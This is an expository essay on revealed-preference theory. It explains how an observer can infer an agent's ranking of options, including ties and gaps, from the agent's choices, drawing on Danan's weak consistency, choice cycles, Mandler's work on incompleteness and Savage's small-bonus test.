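# Recovering an agent's preference ranking from its choices when indifference cannot be observed

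## What an agent likes and what it chooses

A woman likes tea and coffee equally. Every morning a café offers her both, she has to choose one, and she takes tea. An observer who sees only her orders will wrongly conclude that she prefers tea. Watching her for more mornings won't correct his mistake, because her orders will look the same as those of someone who does prefer tea.

Decision theorists study how agents choose and how they ought to choose, and much of their work infers what agents want from what they pick. In *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, the economist Danan (2006) calls the tea drinker's habit indifferent selection. An agent likes two options equally but appears to prefer the one it selects. Most studies record a single pick, but Bouacida ran an experiment that elicited every option the subjects were willing to choose, and found widespread indifference. In the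 experiment behind *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), one or another model of preference explained the choices of nearly 60 per cent of subjects well, and ties made up, on average, as much as 19 per cent of the comparisons in the recovered rankings.

### The basic vocabulary

The standard definitions, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), start from one relation between options and define the other terms using it. The relation is written a ≽ b and means "the agent likes a at least as much as b".

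- Strict preference, a ≻ b: a ≽ b holds and b ≽ a does not. A child who wants the ice cream and would be sorry to get the turnip strictly prefers the ice cream.
- Indifference, a ∼ b: both a ≽ b and b ≽ a hold. This is the tea drinker's attitude to tea and coffee.
- Incomparability: neither holds. Asked whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, a person may have no answer, and "equally bad" may not be her answer either.
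- Completeness: no two options are incomparable. A diner who can place every dish on the menu above, below or level with every other dish has complete preferences over the menu.
- Transitivity: if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as juice, likes tea at least as much as juice.

When an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, an observer who knew them could list the options from most to least liked, with equally liked options on the same line. People usually call this list a ranking.

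Philosophers dispute both properties. Completeness requires more than everyday choices do. A person who must take one of five objects and knows which she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. She would fill some gaps in her preferences if she thought about them, and she could fill those in only one way. She could fill others in several ways, and she may never fill a few, such as the gap between the pyramids and the panda.

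A row of 1,000 cups of coffee shows how indifference can fail to be transitive. The first cup has no sugar, and each later cup has one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste one grain, so a drinker who dislikes sweet coffee may be indifferent between every cup and its neighbour and still strictly prefer the first cup to the last. Each of her ties is real, but no transitive ranking can include all of them and her strict preference. Many economists treat such cases as failures of discrimination or of rationality and keep transitivity as a requirement on rational agents.

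### Two relations

These terms all describe what the agent likes, but the observer in the café sees only what she orders. Danan therefore gives the agent two separate relations over the same options. Cognitive preference, a ≽C b, holds when she likes a at least as much as b. Behavioural preference, a ≽B b, holds when she would select a if she had to choose between a and b. The tea drinker can without contradiction like tea and coffee equally (tea ∼C coffee) and still choose tea over coffee (tea ≻B coffee).

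Completeness is a very weak assumption for behavioural preference, since an agent who has to choose will choose something. For cognitive preference, it means that she has a judgement on every pair of options, which many theorists find too strong an assumption. If she is forced to choose, her choice may not reveal that she lacks a judgement, just as it may not reveal that she is indifferent.

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, make nearly the same distinction, between "mental" and "behavioural" preferences. A person can have mental preferences over things they never get to choose, such as the seasons. According to Rubinstein and Salant, the standard approach in economics assumes that the two relations are identical. This assumption rules out the tea drinker's case from the start.

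Danan places cognitive preference in the ordinalist tradition of the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and behavioural preference in the revealed-preference tradition of Paul Samuelson.

Economists before Pareto mostly explained choice by quantities of pleasure. Pareto objected that nobody could measure those quantities accurately, and argued that social scientists should consider only whether a person likes one option more than another or likes the two equally. Francis Edgeworth, who introduced indifference curves (lines that join the bundles of goods a consumer likes equally), had taken utility as known and derived the curves from it. Pareto instead took the curves as facts supplied by experience and built the theory of the consumer on them. Cirillo, in *Pareto's Contribution to Utility Theory*, quotes his remark that the individual may disappear so long as "he leaves us this photo of his tastes".

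Indifference curves are hard to derive from experience, because they consist entirely of ties and the tea drinker's orders show none. Cirillo reports a related complaint from Firmin Oulès, who later held Pareto's chair at Lausanne, that indifference curves are not objective and never can be.

Samuelson's 1938 proposal was more radical: he wanted to "start anew", drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and define preference as choice, without reference to mental states. Under that definition the tea drinker prefers tea, and there is no further fact for the observer to miss. Most economists did not go that far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dominant reading today as the psychological one, on which preferences are mental evaluations that only rank the options.

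The division between the two men is also less clear than the labels suggest. Moscati (2005) shows in *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971* that Pareto tried both approaches, a behaviourist one in an article of 1900 and an ordinalist one in his later *Manual of Political Economy*, and that Samuelson took up the behaviourist one.

### Weak consistency

If nothing connected liking with choosing, choices would be no evidence of likings at all. The connection has to be loose enough to leave room for the tea drinker and tight enough to be useful. Danan's condition, which he calls compatibility and which also goes by the more descriptive name of weak consistency, is this:

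for all options a and b, if a ≻C b, then a ≻B b.

If the agent strictly likes a more than b, she chooses a over b. This condition doesn't restrict her choice when she likes a and b equally, so she may then take a every time, take b every time, or switch between them.

Weak consistency relates an agent's choices to what she likes, whereas the better-known Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference relates her choices from different menus (sets of options on offer) to each other. The axiom states that if she chooses x from a menu that also contains y, then she never chooses y and not x from a menu containing both. An agent can satisfy either condition without satisfying the other.

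Suppose the woman in the café likes tea and coffee equally and water less. She picks tea when the menu is tea and coffee, and coffee when the menu is tea, coffee and water. Her choices violate the Weak Axiom because she chose tea when coffee was available and coffee when tea was available. But they satisfy weak consistency, since she never chose a drink she liked less than another on the menu.

In a contrasting case, Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person whose behaviour systematically minimises his own happiness, perhaps because of a mental problem or a badly chosen rule of thumb. Some preference relation fits his choices perfectly, so he satisfies the Weak Axiom, but that relation is the reverse of his real preferences.

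Even an agent who meets both conditions may be indifferent among her best options every time she chooses. Rubinstein and Salant discuss agents who choose from a list by finding the options they like best and taking whichever comes first. If the order of the list never changes, such an agent breaks each tie the same way every time, and her choices look exactly like those of an agent with no ties. Regularity is therefore poor evidence of strict preference, although it is the evidence an observer would most naturally use.

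Danan names addiction as a case in which weak consistency can fail. A smoker who sincerely would rather not smoke but lights a cigarette has chosen the option he likes less. This is a much worse problem for the observer than a tie, because the observer will rank the two options backwards. Danan still finds the condition natural in most economic settings, which seems fair for choices between bundles of groceries but less obviously so for choices made under compulsion.

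A second problem is that "likes" is ambiguous. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people choose out of commitment as well as concern for their own welfare, as when they follow traditions, habits or moral maxims. A man who keeps a promise to his own disadvantage violates weak consistency if "likes more" means "expects to be better off with", but satisfies it if liking covers everything he cares about, including promises. The broader reading makes the condition more plausible, but the recovered ranking is then less informative about how well the agent's life is going.

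### A planner who misreads a tie

Danan gives an example of how an observer who mistakes a tie for a preference can do practical harm. A social planner has to choose between two arrangements, a and b, for two people, here called Ruth and Sam. The planner wants to follow their preferences but knows only what each of them picks.

| | Likes | Picks | Planner's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | a more than b | a | a more than b |
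| Sam | a and b equally | b | b more than a |

A move from b to a would make Ruth better off and leave Sam no worse off. Economists call a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody a Pareto improvement, and it is about the least controversial kind of improvement. The planner misses this one because he thinks Ruth and Sam disagree, in which case neither arrangement would be a Pareto improvement on the other. If b is already in place, a planner who acts only on Pareto improvements will leave it there, and Ruth will go without the benefit.

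If *a* were already in place, the same misreading would change nothing. Otherwise, the damage grows with the number of people who prefer *a*. Even if a thousand people shared Ruth's preference, one indifferent person who happened to pick *b* would be enough to hide the improvement.

Rubinstein and Salant argue that the planner cannot avoid the difficulty by defining improvement purely in terms of what people choose, rather than what they like. Their argument uses a simple coordination game that amounts to two people each going to one of two restaurants. Both want above all to meet, and both would rather meet at the first restaurant than at the second. Each person's choices can show that she would go wherever the other was going. They cannot show that she prefers meeting at the first restaurant to meeting at the second, because she does not control where the other person goes. The judgement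 that the first restaurant is the better meeting place for both of them depends on that preference. So even identifying a Pareto improvement requires cognitive preferences, which the planner still has to infer.

### Why not assume that indifferent agents randomise?

Revealed-preference theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that an agent who likes two options equally will visibly randomise between them, for instance by tossing a coin, or will let somebody else decide. The observer can then treat a coin toss as a sign of indifference and a direct choice as a sign of strict preference. Theorists who make this assumption often take behavioural preference to mean that an option is "choosable", meaning that the agent would be willing to end up with it, whether or not she takes it.

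Danan finds the assumption hard to justify because of what indifference means. An agent who is indifferent between tea and coffee sees no harm in taking tea. She has no reason to toss a coin, and if tossing one is any bother, she has a reason not to. Even if she did randomise, she might do it in her head, and an observer would see only that she ordered tea.

Visible randomising by an agent may still be useful evidence, but its absence doesn't show that she has a strict preference. The observer needs to find some other difference in behaviour between a woman who likes tea and coffee equally and one who likes tea more, even if both order tea every day. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1954 that attaching a small sum of money to the coffee might reveal the difference. Any such method needs more data than a single choice from each pair, and assumptions about the agent that go beyond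 weak consistency. The task is to establish which data and assumptions are enough to turn a list of choices into a ranking with its ties marked.

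## What weakly consistent choices settle and what they leave open

Suppose an observer has watched an agent choose from every pair in a set of options, and assumes that her choices are weakly consistent with her likings. When she chooses tea over coffee, he can rule out that she likes coffee more. If her cognitive preferences are complete, she either likes tea more or likes the two equally.

Danan proves the general version of this as a lemma. If behavioural and cognitive preference are both complete, and choices are weakly consistent with likings, then

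≽C = ≽B ∪ ∼C

where ∪ means "together with". Cognitive preference is behavioural preference together with some extra indifferences. The proof shows that each side of the equation contains the other.

- Left to right: suppose she likes a at least as much as b. If she likes a strictly more, then by weak consistency she chooses a, so behavioural preference already contains the pair. Otherwise she likes the two equally, and the pair is one of the indifferences.
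- Right to left: suppose she chooses a over b. Since cognitive preference is complete, she could fail to like a at least as much as b only by strictly liking b more. But then she would have chosen b. So she likes a at least as much as b. The indifferences need no argument, because liking two options equally includes liking each at least as much as the other.

Under these assumptions the observer may mistake a tie for a strict preference, but he can't get two options the wrong way round.

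However, he may make the mistake many times. Danan imagines an agent who chooses between bundles of two goods, say apples and pears. She always takes the bundle with more fruit in total, and when the totals are equal she takes the one with more apples. Her preferences may match her choices exactly, she may care only about the total and use apples to break ties, or she may not care about fruit at all and choose out of habit.

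An observer can give that last explanation for any agent, because an agent who likes everything equally can't violate weak consistency, whatever she chooses. So no record of choices can refute the hypothesis of universal indifference. The same problem appears when economists represent preferences by numbers. Danan discusses "pseudo-utility" functions, which only have to ensure that if a gets a higher number than b, the agent chooses a over b. A function that gives every option the same number meets this condition for any behaviour.

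Pairwise choices and weak consistency can therefore never prove a strict preference. To infer one, the observer needs a further assumption. Danan's assumptions are about how preferences respond to small changes in the options, and they lead to the small-bonus test.

### Counting the rankings that fit

Danan doesn't assume that either relation is transitive, so each pair can be strict or tied regardless of the others. Four options make six pairs, so 2⁶ = 64 different cognitive preferences fit any full set of picks.

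Transitivity cuts this number sharply. Suppose an agent chooses a over b, c and d, then b over c and d, and then c over d. The observer knows that a ≽C b ≽C c ≽C d. Each of the three neighbouring pairs may be strict or tied, and once he fixes those three the rest of the ranking follows. That leaves 2³ = 8 rankings:

- with no ties between neighbours: a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d
- with one: a ∼ b ≻ c ≻ d, a ≻ b ∼ c ≻ d, and a ≻ b ≻ c ∼ d
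- with two: a ∼ b ∼ c ≻ d, a ∼ b ≻ c ∼ d, and a ≻ b ∼ c ∼ d
- with three: a ∼ b ∼ c ∼ d

If an agent chooses among n options in a consistent order, 2ⁿ⁻¹ preference rankings remain possible, because an observer cannot tell which neighbours in that order are tied. This is a small fraction of the rankings that were possible before she chose. When ties are allowed, four options have 75 possible rankings, of which 8 remain after her choices, and ten options have 102,247,563, of which 512 remain.

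He could report whichever ranking has the fewest ties, but that would be a convention, and it gives the wrong answer for the tea drinker.

### How inconsistent choices reveal ties

Now suppose that the agent still chooses a over everything else, but chooses b over c, c over d, and d over b. Under the present assumptions, we can learn more about the agent's ranking from these choices than from the consistent ones, even though an economist might want to discard them as irrational.

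The observer knows that b ≽C c, c ≽C d and d ≽C b. By transitivity, c ≽C d and d ≽C b give c ≽C b. Since b ≽C c as well, the agent likes b and c equally. The same reasoning works for the other two pairs, so b, c and d are all tied. The agent may like a strictly more than these three or equally, so two rankings remain: a ≻ b ∼ c ∼ d and a ∼ b ∼ c ∼ d.

The inference works because, if an agent has complete, transitive preferences and always takes what she strictly prefers, her pairwise choices among three options can form a cycle only if she is indifferent among all three. If she strictly preferred one option to the one she rejected for it, she would have made at least one of the other two choices differently.

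The general procedure, for an agent who has chosen from every pair, is this:

1. For each pair, draw an arrow from the option she chose to the option she rejected.
2. Put two options in the same group if a path of arrows leads from each to the other. She likes all the options in a group equally. An option that belongs to no cycle is a group by itself.
3. Put the groups in order. Between any two groups all the arrows point the same way, because an arrow pointing back would create a cycle and merge the groups.
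4. If there are k groups, let each of the k − 1 neighbouring pairs of groups be strict or tied. This gives 2 to the power k − 1 rankings.

For example, a woman chooses among six drinks. She takes tea over everything else, coffee over cocoa, cocoa over juice, and juice over coffee. She takes any of those four over milk or water, and milk over water. The groups, from most to least preferred, are tea; coffee, cocoa and juice; milk; and water. These four groups leave 8 possible rankings, whereas perfectly consistent choices among six drinks would have left 32.

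With four options there are 64 possible sets of picks, and they fall into four patterns.

| Pattern | Groups | Rankings left | Sets of picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cycle | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| One option beats a cycle of three | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| One option loses to a cycle of three | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| A single cycle through all four | 1 | 1 | 24 |

An agent who likes all four options equally, and picks at random from each pair, has a 24 in 64 chance of producing a cycle through all of them, which tells the observer her whole ranking. She has the same chance of making choices that form a consistent order. As the set grows, her choices are much more likely to reveal some indifference. With ten options, random picks would form a consistent order only about once in ten million tries.

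An indifferent agent with a fixed habit, such as taking whichever drink comes first in the alphabet, never produces a cycle. A long record without cycles is therefore evidence mainly against random picking.

The procedure also goes wrong if likings aren't transitive, as with the drinker who can't tell any of her 1,000 cups of coffee from its neighbour. Suppose she happens to take the sweeter cup from every neighbouring pair, but takes the unsweetened cup over the sweetest because she likes it more. Her choices are weakly consistent and form a cycle through all 1,000 cups, so the observer would wrongly conclude that sugar makes no difference to her.

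Researchers still dispute how often people's preferences are intransitive. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) describes violations of transitivity as rare and contested, but reports some itself. Cycles in choices can also come from mistakes, and handling those requires statistical methods.

### When the agent may have no ranking

The inference from cycles to ties depends just as much on completeness. Without it, the second half of the lemma's proof fails. If the agent chooses a over b, she still doesn't strictly prefer b, but she may not like a at least as much as b either, because she may have no judgement about how the two compare.

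The economist Michael Mandler has argued since his 2005 paper *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* that an agent's choices can form a cycle even though her judgements are transitive and her conduct is sensible.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a well-known 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. The experimenters gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups faced the same outcomes, taking home a mug or money, but the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers.

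The two groups were different people, but one person could behave as both medians suggest. Offered a mug or $4, she takes the $4. Once she owns a mug, she keeps it rather than accept $6. She also takes $6 over $4. These choices form a cycle, so the grouping procedure treats all three options as tied, which wrongly implies that she doesn't care whether she gets $4 or $6.

The example in Mandler's *Introduction* to *Economics without Preferences* (2025) has the same structure and suggests a better reading. An agent strictly prefers $6 to $4 but can't rank a mug against either sum. When she can't rank two options, she keeps what she already owns. If she swapped freely instead, she might trade $6 for the mug and then the mug for $4, and end up $2 poorer. In a later chapter, *The Rationality of Choice*, Mandler (2025) therefore treats gaps between buying and selling prices as a consequence of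 rationality, whereas many behavioural economists see them as a violation of it.

A cycle of three choices still tells the observer something if he allows for such gaps and keeps transitivity. At most one of the three pairs can be a strict preference, because two would force the agent to reverse the remaining choice. If one pair is strict, as with the $6 and the $4, then the other two must both be gaps. A tie in either place would carry the strict preference across and contradict one of her choices. Completeness left exactly one possibility for a cycle of three, a tie among all of them. Without it there are eight:

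- all three options are tied (one way)
- no two options are comparable (one way)
- two options are tied and she can't compare the remaining one with either (three ways)
- she strictly prefers one option to another and can't compare the remaining one with either (three ways)

Any record of choices is consistent with an agent who cannot compare any two options, just as it is with one who is indifferent between all of them. An observer who drops the assumption that preferences are complete therefore has two trivial explanations to rule out.

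Mandler thinks gaps are much more common than ties. He describes two people choosing a film, each of whom claims to be indifferent and asks the other to decide. In standard consumer theory, the bundles that a person likes exactly as much as a given bundle form a thin curve, so two options should almost never lie on the same curve. Yet people often can't say which of two options they prefer. Mandler concludes that they are usually unable to rank the options, rather than indifferent between them.

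This argument is strong for bundles of goods that vary continuously, and for agents who notice every small difference. It is weaker for someone who only sorts films into "good", "all right" and "bad", since she will have many ties. We can't tell from choices from single menus which of these accounts is right. In *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, Mandler (2009) finds that indifference and incompleteness lead to the same behaviour in one-shot choices, and distinguishes them by which sequences of trades the agent can safely make.

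### Is there anything left to recover?

So far the observer has been looking for a fact about the agent that her choices only partly reveal. Some economists, like Samuelson in 1938, deny that such a fact exists. On this behaviourist view, a preference is a summary of choices, and economics should not study what goes on in the agent's head. The best-known modern statement of the view is Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005).

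Econlib (2006) gave Gul and Pesendorfer's essay a mixed review soon after it appeared. The reviewer agreed that findings in one field can't contradict another if the two are about entirely different things, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But he complained that Gul and Pesendorfer came close to making economics a separate subject by definition.

Mentalists hold that a preference is a state of the agent that explains her choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends this view, as do Franz Dietrich and Christian List.

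Eight rankings fit an agent who chooses in the order a, b, c, d. If a preference is a summary of choices, then a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d is the obvious ranking to use, because it is the only one that determines all six pairwise choices, and there is no further question about which ranking is true. A mentalist would answer that exactly one of the eight is true of the agent, whether or not anybody can find out which. If she was indifferent between a and b and took a because it was nearer, then a ranking that puts a strictly above b gives the right choice but the wrong explanation.

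No ranking records all the cyclic choices, so a behaviourist has to say that this agent has no transitive preference, but a mentalist can say that she has a transitive ranking with a three-way tie.

New menus can resolve some of the disagreement between rankings that allow different choices from those menus. Two such rankings are a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d and a ∼ b ≻ c ≻ d. Weak consistency extends naturally to larger menus: the agent never takes an option when the menu contains something she strictly likes more. If she is offered a, b and c together, she must take a under the first ranking but may take either a or b under the second. If she takes b, the observer can discard the first ranking. The café customer who switched from tea to coffee when water was added to the menu revealed a tie in this way.

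A new option can also reveal the tie. Suppose she has already chosen a over b. If she then chooses a new option, e, over a, and later b over e, her choices form a cycle, which could not happen if she strictly preferred a to b.

Observing choices from more menus can prove that two options are tied, but not that they aren't. If she takes a from the larger menu, the observer learns nothing about whether the options are tied, because an indifferent agent may make any choice that a strict preference would require. To get evidence that they aren't tied, he needs a situation in which indifference would force a choice that strict preference would not. Adding a small bonus to the unchosen option is meant to create one.

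A behaviourist can accept all of this, since each test is about what the agent would choose. The two sides disagree about an agent who always chooses tea whenever it's on the menu, but wouldn't mind at all if the café ran out. The behaviourist says she prefers tea, which leads to the planner's error over Ruth and Sam. That error seems serious if the point of learning people's preferences is to do well by them, but it doesn't matter if the point is only to forecast how much tea the café will sell.

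Schipper (2009) argues in *How mindless is standard economics really?* that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because some of its content can't be revealed by any general choice procedure. If so, a behaviourist ban on such evidence would exclude some standard economics as well as psychology.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to what they call "preference purification", an approach they find in much behavioural welfare economics and in Hausman's work. When someone's choices are inconsistent, economists who use this approach treat some of them as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences she would have acted on if she had reasoned properly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that these economists picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In their view, the economists describe the psychology of the shell in detail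 but offer none for the agent inside, whose rationality they take for granted.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment in which Joe's choice of food in a cafeteria depends on which dishes are at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is just like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. These abilities don't determine how much he likes cream cake, so it's hard to see why better reasoning should lead him to a single fixed ranking of the dishes, regardless of their position.

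Treating inconsistent choices as ties avoids part of this objection. If Joe likes cake and fruit equally and takes whichever is in front, he has made no mistake, and the observer needn't imagine a wiser Joe who would have chosen differently. But this reading still assumes that Joe's ranking stays the same when the counter is rearranged. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise Sunstein and Thaler, the leading advocates of nudging people towards better choices, for relying on context-independent preferences without defending them. An observer who infers ties from cycles also needs to defend that assumption.

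Mandler gives a good reason to try one stable set of judgements before any other hypothesis. The hypothesis that a single set explains all of an agent's choices over time can be wrong, so it has predictive content. An economist who may assign her a new preference for every situation can accommodate anything she does. This argument doesn't show that every agent has a stable set of judgements. It also carries less weight if the observer freely assumes ties and gaps, since enough of either will fit any choices too.

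The two sides still differ over the mug. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden see no way to decide whether $7.12 is irrationally high or $3.12 irrationally low. Mandler would say that the owner has no exact valuation to get wrong. Neither view gives the observer a precise price for the mug or a reason to doubt that she prefers $6 to $4. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accept that an economist may reasonably assume customers would rather pay less when energy suppliers sell an identical product at different prices. A recovery method that assumes people prefer more money to less therefore starts from a preference that even these critics accept.

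## Using small bonuses to reveal indifference

Suppose the café offers the tea drinker a cent to take coffee instead. If she likes the two drinks equally, coffee plus a cent is better than tea, so she should switch. If she likes tea more, she should turn down the offer when the sum is small enough.

Savage (1972) describes this test in one paragraph of *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. Just before it, he defines preference by decision, so that a person prefers one act to another if he would choose it when he had to take one of the two. Savage notes that this definition leaves out people who regard the two acts as equivalent. He suggests that such a person would presumably choose whichever act carried an arbitrarily small bonus.

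Savage's acts can turn out differently depending on the state of the world, so he attaches the bonus to the consequences in every state. In his omelette example, a man can break a sixth egg, which may be rotten, straight into a bowl with five good ones or into a saucer first. Suppose he gets a cent for using the bowl, but only if the egg is good. His answer then depends partly on how far he trusts the egg. Paying him the cent whether the egg is good or rotten avoids this.

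Savage wrote that the test "begs the question to some extent", because whoever runs it must already know what counts as a small bonus. He objected more strongly to the alternative of asking the person whether he had a definite preference or had chosen haphazardly. He wanted to settle the matter, at least in principle, by the person's decisions rather than by answers to introspective questions.

Let b + ε stand for option b with a bonus of size ε attached. If an agent has chosen a over b, Savage's test works like this:

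- She likes a and b equally if she takes b + ε over a for every bonus, however small.
- She strictly likes a more if she still takes a over b + ε for some small enough bonus.

A single reversal doesn't show indifference, because a woman who values tea half a cent more than coffee will also switch to coffee for a one-cent bonus.

### What the test assumes

Danan, in a 2006 working paper published in a journal in 2008, works out what must be true of an agent for this test to give the right answer. He keeps completeness and weak consistency and adds two assumptions about the agent's preferences. Both require a notion of closeness between options. For example, a bundle of fruit is close to the same bundle with an extra gram of pears.

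- Continuity: if she strictly likes a more than b, then she also strictly likes a more than every option close enough to b.
- Nonsatiation: if she likes b at least as much as a, then arbitrarily close to b there are options that she strictly likes more than a.

The textbook version of nonsatiation requires only that every option has a slightly better option near it. The two versions are equivalent if the agent's preferences are transitive, but Danan doesn't assume that they are.

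Under these assumptions, Danan's Theorem 1 recovers cognitive preference from choices:

b ≽C a if and only if she would choose b, or options arbitrarily close to b, over a.

The proof has two halves.

- Left to right: suppose she likes b at least as much as a. By nonsatiation, there are options arbitrarily close to b that she strictly likes more than a. By weak consistency, she chooses them over a.
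- Right to left: suppose she would choose options arbitrarily close to b over a. If she strictly liked a more than b, then by continuity she would strictly like a more than everything close enough to b, and she would choose a over all of it. She doesn't, so by completeness she likes b at least as much as a.

An observer who has seen an agent choose a over b knows that a ≽C b. He only needs to find out whether b ≽C a as well, so he looks for tiny changes to b that would make her choose it. Danan therefore characterises indifferent selection as a discontinuity in behaviour, where the agent's choice changes abruptly even though her preferences vary smoothly.

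Theorem 1 lets the observer correctly identify the agent's cognitive preference if it is continuous and nonsatiated. Theorem 2 lets him check from her choices whether she could have such a preference. One exists, and is unique, exactly when her choices are archimedean and are nonsatiated in the same sense as the preference. Danan calls her choices archimedean if, whenever she takes a over b, there are options arbitrarily close to a, each of which she takes over everything close enough to b.

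Danan's deliberately strange example of an agent who fails this is someone who chooses between numbers. She values a rational number x at x and an irrational number x at −x, and takes whichever number she values more. She takes 0 over −1, but she values irrational numbers arbitrarily close to −1 at about 1, so she takes those over anything near 0. Her choices differ too often between nearby numbers to come from continuous, nonsatiated preferences.

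So choices can refute Danan's assumptions, whereas no choices could refute the hypothesis of universal indifference when the observer assumed only weak consistency.

### Apples and pears

In Danan's example, a buyer chooses the bundle with the most fruit in total and breaks ties by choosing the one with more apples. Her preferences might match her choices exactly, or she might care only about the total, or she might not care about fruit at all. Assuming continuity rules out the first explanation and assuming nonsatiation rules out the third, so she must care only about the total.

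Suppose the shop sells fruit by weight, so that it can add as little as it likes to a bundle.

| Bundle | Apples | Pears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 kg | 2 kg | 5 kg |
| b | 2 kg | 3 kg | 5 kg |
| c | 1 kg | 3 kg | 4 kg |

She takes a over b because a has more apples. She switches to b if the shop adds 100 grams of pears to it, or one gram, or even a thousandth of a gram. She also takes a over c, but adding 100 or even 900 grams of pears to c doesn't make her switch.

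So she likes a and b equally. If she strictly preferred a to b, then by continuity she would still strictly prefer a when b came with a small enough bonus, and she would choose a. But she chooses b whenever it comes with a bonus, however small.

She must also strictly like a more than c. If she liked c at least as much as a, then by nonsatiation there would be bundles very close to c that she strictly liked more than a, and she would choose them over a. But every bundle very close to c weighs about 4 kilos, and she turns them all down.

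The same argument works for any two bundles, so she cares only about total quantity. Continuity rules out the explanation that her preferences match her choices, and nonsatiation rules out the explanation that she is indifferent between all bundles.

This buyer never chooses in a cycle, so an observer who could infer ties only from cycles would find none, while the bonus test reveals them all. The test also recovers the same ranking when Danan changes the example so that the buyer does choose in a cycle, taking two kilos of apples over one kilo of each fruit, one kilo of each over two kilos of pears, and two kilos of pears over two kilos of apples.

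The example also gives a use for pseudo-utility functions. Under such a function, the agent always chooses an option with a higher number over one with a lower number, but may choose either when the numbers are equal. No ordinary utility function represents the buyer's choices, because it would also have to reflect how she breaks ties, but total weight is a continuous pseudo-utility function for them. A constant function would be one too, so Danan requires that the function have no highest or lowest value within any open region. The function is then unique up to changes that preserve the order, so the cube of the weight would work as well as the weight.

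### Adding money

Danan pairs each basic option with a sum of money, which may be positive or negative. This makes the method work for options such as films or jobs, which aren't close together in the way that two bundles of fruit are. Only the sums need to be close, however different the options are.

In this setting he replaces nonsatiation with monotonicity: if the agent likes b at least as much as a, then she strictly likes b + ε more than a, for every bonus ε above zero. Theorem 3 then makes Savage's test exact:

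b ≽C a if and only if she chooses b + ε over a for every ε > 0.

Theorem 4 gives the matching conditions on the agent's choices. If she takes b over a, she must still take b after somebody adds money to it. If she takes a over b, then for any addition to a, however small, some addition to b must be small enough that she still takes a. When her choices meet these conditions, exactly one continuous and monotonic cognitive preference fits them.

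This version works even for someone who only sorts films into "good", "all right" and "bad". She is indifferent between many films, but she can still prefer any film with an extra cent to the same film without it, which is all that monotonicity requires.

Danan suggests that the bonus could be quality or earlier delivery instead of money, provided that the agent always wants more of it and that it can come in arbitrarily small amounts. The observer can also make the chosen option slightly worse instead of making the unchosen one slightly better.

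### Running the test

An observer could run the test as follows.

1. Choose a good that the agent wants. Check this by offering b and b + ε. She should take b + ε.
2. Offer a and b. Suppose she takes a.
3. Offer a and b + ε. If she still takes a, she strictly likes a more, and the test is over.
4. If she switches to b + ε, reduce the bonus and repeat step 3.
5. Also offer a + ε and b. She should take a + ε, whether she strictly likes a more or likes the two equally. If she takes b, something in the assumptions is wrong.

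If the observer hands over whatever the agent picks each time, earlier choices may affect later ones. Savage discusses this problem with the example of a hot man who would like a swim most, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Once he has had his swim, an offer of a shower or a beer is a choice between a swim and a shower or a swim and a beer, so it may not show how he ranks a shower and a beer on their own. W. Allen Wallis suggested to Savage that the man rank all three, the experimenter draw two at random, and the man get whichever he ranked higher. In the bonus test, the observer can likewise collect all the choices first and then honour one at random.

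Step 3 can prove a strict preference with a single question. If the agent chooses a over b + ε, then by weak consistency and completeness she likes a at least as much as b + ε. If she also liked b at least as much as a, then by monotonicity she would strictly prefer b + ε to a, a contradiction. So she strictly prefers a to b. This argument doesn't require continuity.

An observer can use small bonuses to prove a strict preference, but no finite number of questions can prove a tie, because he can always try a smaller bonus. Extra menus and cycles let him prove ties but never strict preferences, so he has good reason to use both kinds of evidence.

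### How much a real bonus shows

Real bonuses can't be made arbitrarily small. Suppose an agent values options a, b and c at 10.00, 9.97 and 9.94 on some scale, and a bonus adds its own value to the option it accompanies. Without bonuses, she chooses a over b, b over c, and a over c. The observer then adds a bonus to the unchosen option in each pair.

| Pair | Unchosen option + 0.05 | Result | Unchosen option + 0.01 | Result |
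|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (10.00) and b (9.97) | 10.02 | She switches | 9.98 | She keeps a |
| b (9.97) and c (9.94) | 9.99 | She switches | 9.95 | She keeps b |
| a (10.00) and c (9.94) | 9.99 | She keeps a | 9.95 | She keeps a |

With a bonus of 0.05, the agent appears indifferent between a and b and between b and c, but strictly prefers a to c. No transitive ranking fits this pattern. With a bonus of 0.01, the observer finds that the agent strictly prefers a to b and b to c. The agent's preferences are transitive, but the larger bonus makes them look intransitive.

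He could have suspected that a and b were not tied without trying a smaller bonus. In the 0.05 test, she keeps a rather than take c + 0.05, but takes c + 0.05 over b. If a and b were tied, both would have to be worth exactly as much to her as c + 0.05, which would be a coincidence.

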